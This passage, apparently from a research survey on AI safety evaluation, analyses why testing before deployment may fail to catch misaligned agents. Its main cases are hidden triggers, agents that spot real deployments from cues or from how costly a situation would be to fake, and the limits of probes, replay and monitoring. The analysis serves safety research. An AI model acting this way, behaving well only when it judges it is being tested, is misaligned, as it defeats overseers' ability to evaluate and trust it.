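An evaluator who chooses inputs in response to earlier outputs might find triggers sooner. Srivastava handles this case by placing the triggers at random, so that no strategy finds them faster than guessing, and obtains a bound of (εL/4) × (1 − mε). The bound is only about 0.00002 in the example, because triggers placed at random are as rare in deployment as in the test. Srivastava has to give the deployment environment a cryptographic secret that the evaluator lacks to make triggers common in deployment but practically impossible for such an evaluator to find. This construction proves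 that such a gap can exist, but not that one is likely to arise by accident.

### Situations that the test never reaches

Liu's *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (ICML 2026) examines the case of an agent with a trigger that the test can't reach. As in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, an unsafe policy can pass by copying a safe one on every history that the evaluation reaches and failing only on the rest. If the evaluation reaches the bad histories with a small probability ε, the number of episodes needed to detect the unsafe policy grows in proportion to 1/ε. If the evaluation can't reach them at all, ε is zero and more testing doesn't help.

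Liu also describes ways to repair the inference, which the paper calls bridge assumptions. They include extending the test to the missing histories, restricting which policies are possible, and using trusted evidence other than behaviour. For a coding agent, a developer who cannot test force-pushes might block them in deployment. A TV certificate is also a bridge, because it limits how often deployment can produce histories that the test does not cover.

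In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show how much such an assumption has to cover when an agent can try repeatedly. They study evaluations that divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. The evaluator wants to show, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task.

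This record is enough for a deployment of at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. The same clean record can therefore support very different claims about two simulations that differ only in how much progress a failure erases.

Even the figure of 10 depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the agent's chance of success at each milestone in deployment never exceeds its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The evaluation does not test this assumption, and a limit on the average chance is not enough. Suppose that in 1% of deployments some hidden circumstance makes every attempt succeed, and in the rest every attempt fails. For a task with two milestones, the chance of passing both on the first try is then 1%, a hundred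 times the 0.01% that independent attempts with a 1% success rate would give.

### The stakes themselves differ

Two arguments claim that the gap between test and deployment is more than a matter of sample size. One is the starting point of *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, a post about misaligned agents, meaning agents whose goals conflict with their developers' intentions. It runs roughly as follows:

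1. A test of an untrusted agent has to prevent serious harm.
2. A useful deployment gives the agent some power to cause harm.
3. The two environments therefore differ, however good the simulation is.
4. The agent can notice the difference in at least some deployed runs.
5. A misaligned agent may behave well until it does.

If all of this is true, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about the runs that matter most.

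The need to prevent harm varies, since an engineer can let an agent destroy real files that nobody needs. The power that deployment gives an agent also varies. Many coding agents run in containers during ordinary use, so a test in an identical container removes little of their power.

Environments can differ in the consequences of an action without differing in what the agent sees. Deleting a customer's only copy of a file can produce the same blank response as deleting a disposable duplicate, so TV can be zero even though the stakes are very different.

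The argument therefore depends on whether the agent notices that a run is real. Noticing becomes more plausible with longer runs and wider access, because real actions have effects that come back to the agent, such as a colleague's reply or a payment. The agent doesn't have to notice often. If one deployed run in a million contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, that sign adds only 0.000001 to the total variation distance, too little for any feasible sample to detect, but about ten such runs would still occur in ten million.

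Comparing environments cannot settle whether the agent is waiting for deployment, because that is a claim about its goals. Models change their behaviour according to what they think a test is for, but that is not evidence that they plan to wait for deployment. For a model without such a plan, the difference in stakes is just another way a simulation may be inaccurate.

The difference in stakes also makes the agent's awareness hard to measure. Directly checking whether a new model behaves differently in deployment requires deploying it before the test has justified doing so.

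### Situations that cost too much to stage

The other argument is about money and effort. In a post written with a colleague, Vojta argues that an agent does not need proof that its situation is real. It only needs to judge that nobody would have paid to fake it. The premises are:

1. The agent is capable, strategic and misaligned, and knows roughly how developers test models.
2. Some situations would cost more to stage than any evaluator would spend.
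3. The agent can recognise many of these situations.
4. Developers will eventually put capable agents into such situations, including some where the agent could do great harm.
5. The agent behaves well whenever a test would be affordable.

Vojta concludes that testing before deployment cannot, by itself, give any assurance about such an agent.

Vojta makes the assumptions about the agent explicitly conditional, claiming only that passing tests would not rule out such agents, not that they are likely.

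The argument depends on the claim about the resources a test requires, and Vojta calls that claim a conjecture. The case for it is that important tasks involve large amounts of information, and every invented detail must be consistent with all the others and with what the agent already knows. A formal proof would need a theory of how the resources required for a test grow with the complexity of the task, and no such theory exists yet.

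The effort required also depends on who is testing. An AI company already has its own internal documents, which an outside researcher would have to invent. The effort can also fall. One commenter on the post suggests generating the environment as the agent explores it, and rewinding the run whenever the agent finds a contradiction. Vojta replies that in a complicated situation the contradiction may go back many steps, and that the evaluator may not know what aroused the agent's suspicion. Vojta's objection seems right for now, but language models that write more consistent environments would weaken it.

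The agent can also misjudge whether a situation is real, because it has to estimate the tester's budget and tools, possibly from outdated training data. If it overestimates the cost of simulating the situation, it will misbehave in a test and reveal itself. The argument therefore holds only for situations that would cost so much more to simulate than any plausible budget allows that such errors don't matter.

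If the conjecture about cost is true, such situations will almost certainly arise. Companies build capable agents to do valuable work, and they already give agents access to real code and internal data. A developer could refuse to deploy agents where no realistic test is possible, but would give up some of the agents' most valuable uses.

### Bounding what a model can detect today

One reply is that current models have limited abilities, so an evaluator may be able to show that they cannot recognise deployment. The post on the safe-to-dangerous shift proposes using human experts as stand-ins for the model. The experts explore a copy of the evaluation and an environment with the real powers of a deployment, such as internet access, and try to tell which is which. Because the experts are trustworthy, this avoids the risk of giving those powers to an untrusted model. The evaluators also train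 a classifier, built from the model under test, on the experts' transcripts to detect patterns in text that people miss.

If this combination fails, a model of roughly expert ability would probably fail too. But the sample has to be large, because if the experts classify 50 of 100 sessions correctly, their true accuracy could still be almost 59%, an advantage of about 0.17.

Another gap in the proposal, which the post acknowledges, is that the classifier receives only what the experts chose to look at, whereas a model might use its superior reading of text to decide where to look. A commenter also objects that a modest number of sessions can't show how recognisable the most recognisable of a billion deployments will be, which is the same limit that the rule of three describes. The method can bound average recognition by agents no better than the experts, but it cannot exclude a rare giveaway.

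### Limiting what the agent can inspect

An evaluator can also remove cues by giving the agent less information, provided the same limits apply in deployment. For example, if the agent has no internet access in either setting, the simulation doesn't have to imitate the internet. But if the agent has access only in deployment, it can tell from the access that it is not in the simulation.

Vojta suggests lowering the quality of deployment data to a level a test can reproduce, such as by reducing a camera's resolution. Adding the same noise to response times in both settings, as in a certificate for blurred TV, follows the same principle. Vojta is much less hopeful about planting errors in deployment to make the test's errors less conspicuous, because developers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

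Limiting what an agent can access can make it less useful. A coding agent may work well without the internet, but an agent that prepares a company's accounts needs the real figures. A developer under pressure may also relax the limits in deployment and forget to repeat the test.

### Replaying real situations

Replaying recorded sessions avoids much of the work of staging, because the history up to the chosen point is real. It works best for organisations that already have the data. OpenAI observes that outside evaluators generally cannot get private user conversations, so the developer may be the only one able to run the most realistic tests.

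Replay is still a form of sampling, so it can miss rare behaviours. AlgeriaTech reports that OpenAI's method cannot reliably identify behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages. Replay also covers only situations that an earlier model encountered, whereas the argument from cost is mainly about the new responsibilities that developers give to more capable models.

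The replay must also hide what has happened since. Vojta gives the example of testing an agent on a grant proposal after its author has submitted it. The deadline has passed, and a confirmation email may be in the inbox. An evaluator can remove these clues for a single proposal, but doing so for months of work across a company would be much harder.

Suppose a developer could overcome all these problems and run N perfectly realistic tests before each real use. An agent that misbehaves at random, with the same small probability every time, would then be about N times as likely to do so first in a test as in real use. The two would be about equally likely with one test per use, but a developer who runs 10,000 tests for ten million uses has only one test per thousand uses.

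### Monitoring and evidence from inside the model

Monitoring observes the target environment itself, so the sample grows with the deployment. Suppose a harmful event would occur 3,000 times in ten million runs, a monitor catches each occurrence immediately with probability 90%, and the developer removes the cause after the first alarm. The event then occurs about 1.1 times on average, instead of 3,000. If the monitor catches only 10% of occurrences, the average is 10. Monitoring therefore helps greatly with events that a company can survive once, but not with irreversible harm or harm that the monitor can't detect.

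Rare events also make alarms hard to interpret. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, ten million runs produce about 10,000 false alarms, while an event that occurs once in a million runs adds only about ten real ones.

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that simple classifiers, called probes, could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B. The probes classified existing deception tests as test-like. Before release, an evaluator could use probes to find unconvincing scenarios without trusting the model's own answer about whether a scenario is a test.

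Srivastava shows how to estimate the frequency of triggers with an imperfect probe. If the probe flags a fraction q of all deployment inputs, b of triggers and f of other inputs, the frequency is (q − f)/(b − f). For example, if q is 18%, b is 90% and f is 10%, triggers make up 10% of inputs. But the paper's correction for the loss on triggers is wrong. If the loss in this example is 1 on triggers and 0 on other inputs, the correction gives 0.56 for triggers instead of 1, so the sample size that Srivastava derives from it is unreliable.

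Estimating the frequency this way also requires inputs from deployment, and the probe must have the same accuracy on those inputs as on the labelled examples used to measure it. A probe trained without examples of genuine high-stakes situations may fail to detect the model's response to one. Vojta adds that if developers could reliably read a model's intentions, they could check its alignment directly and would have less need for realistic tests.
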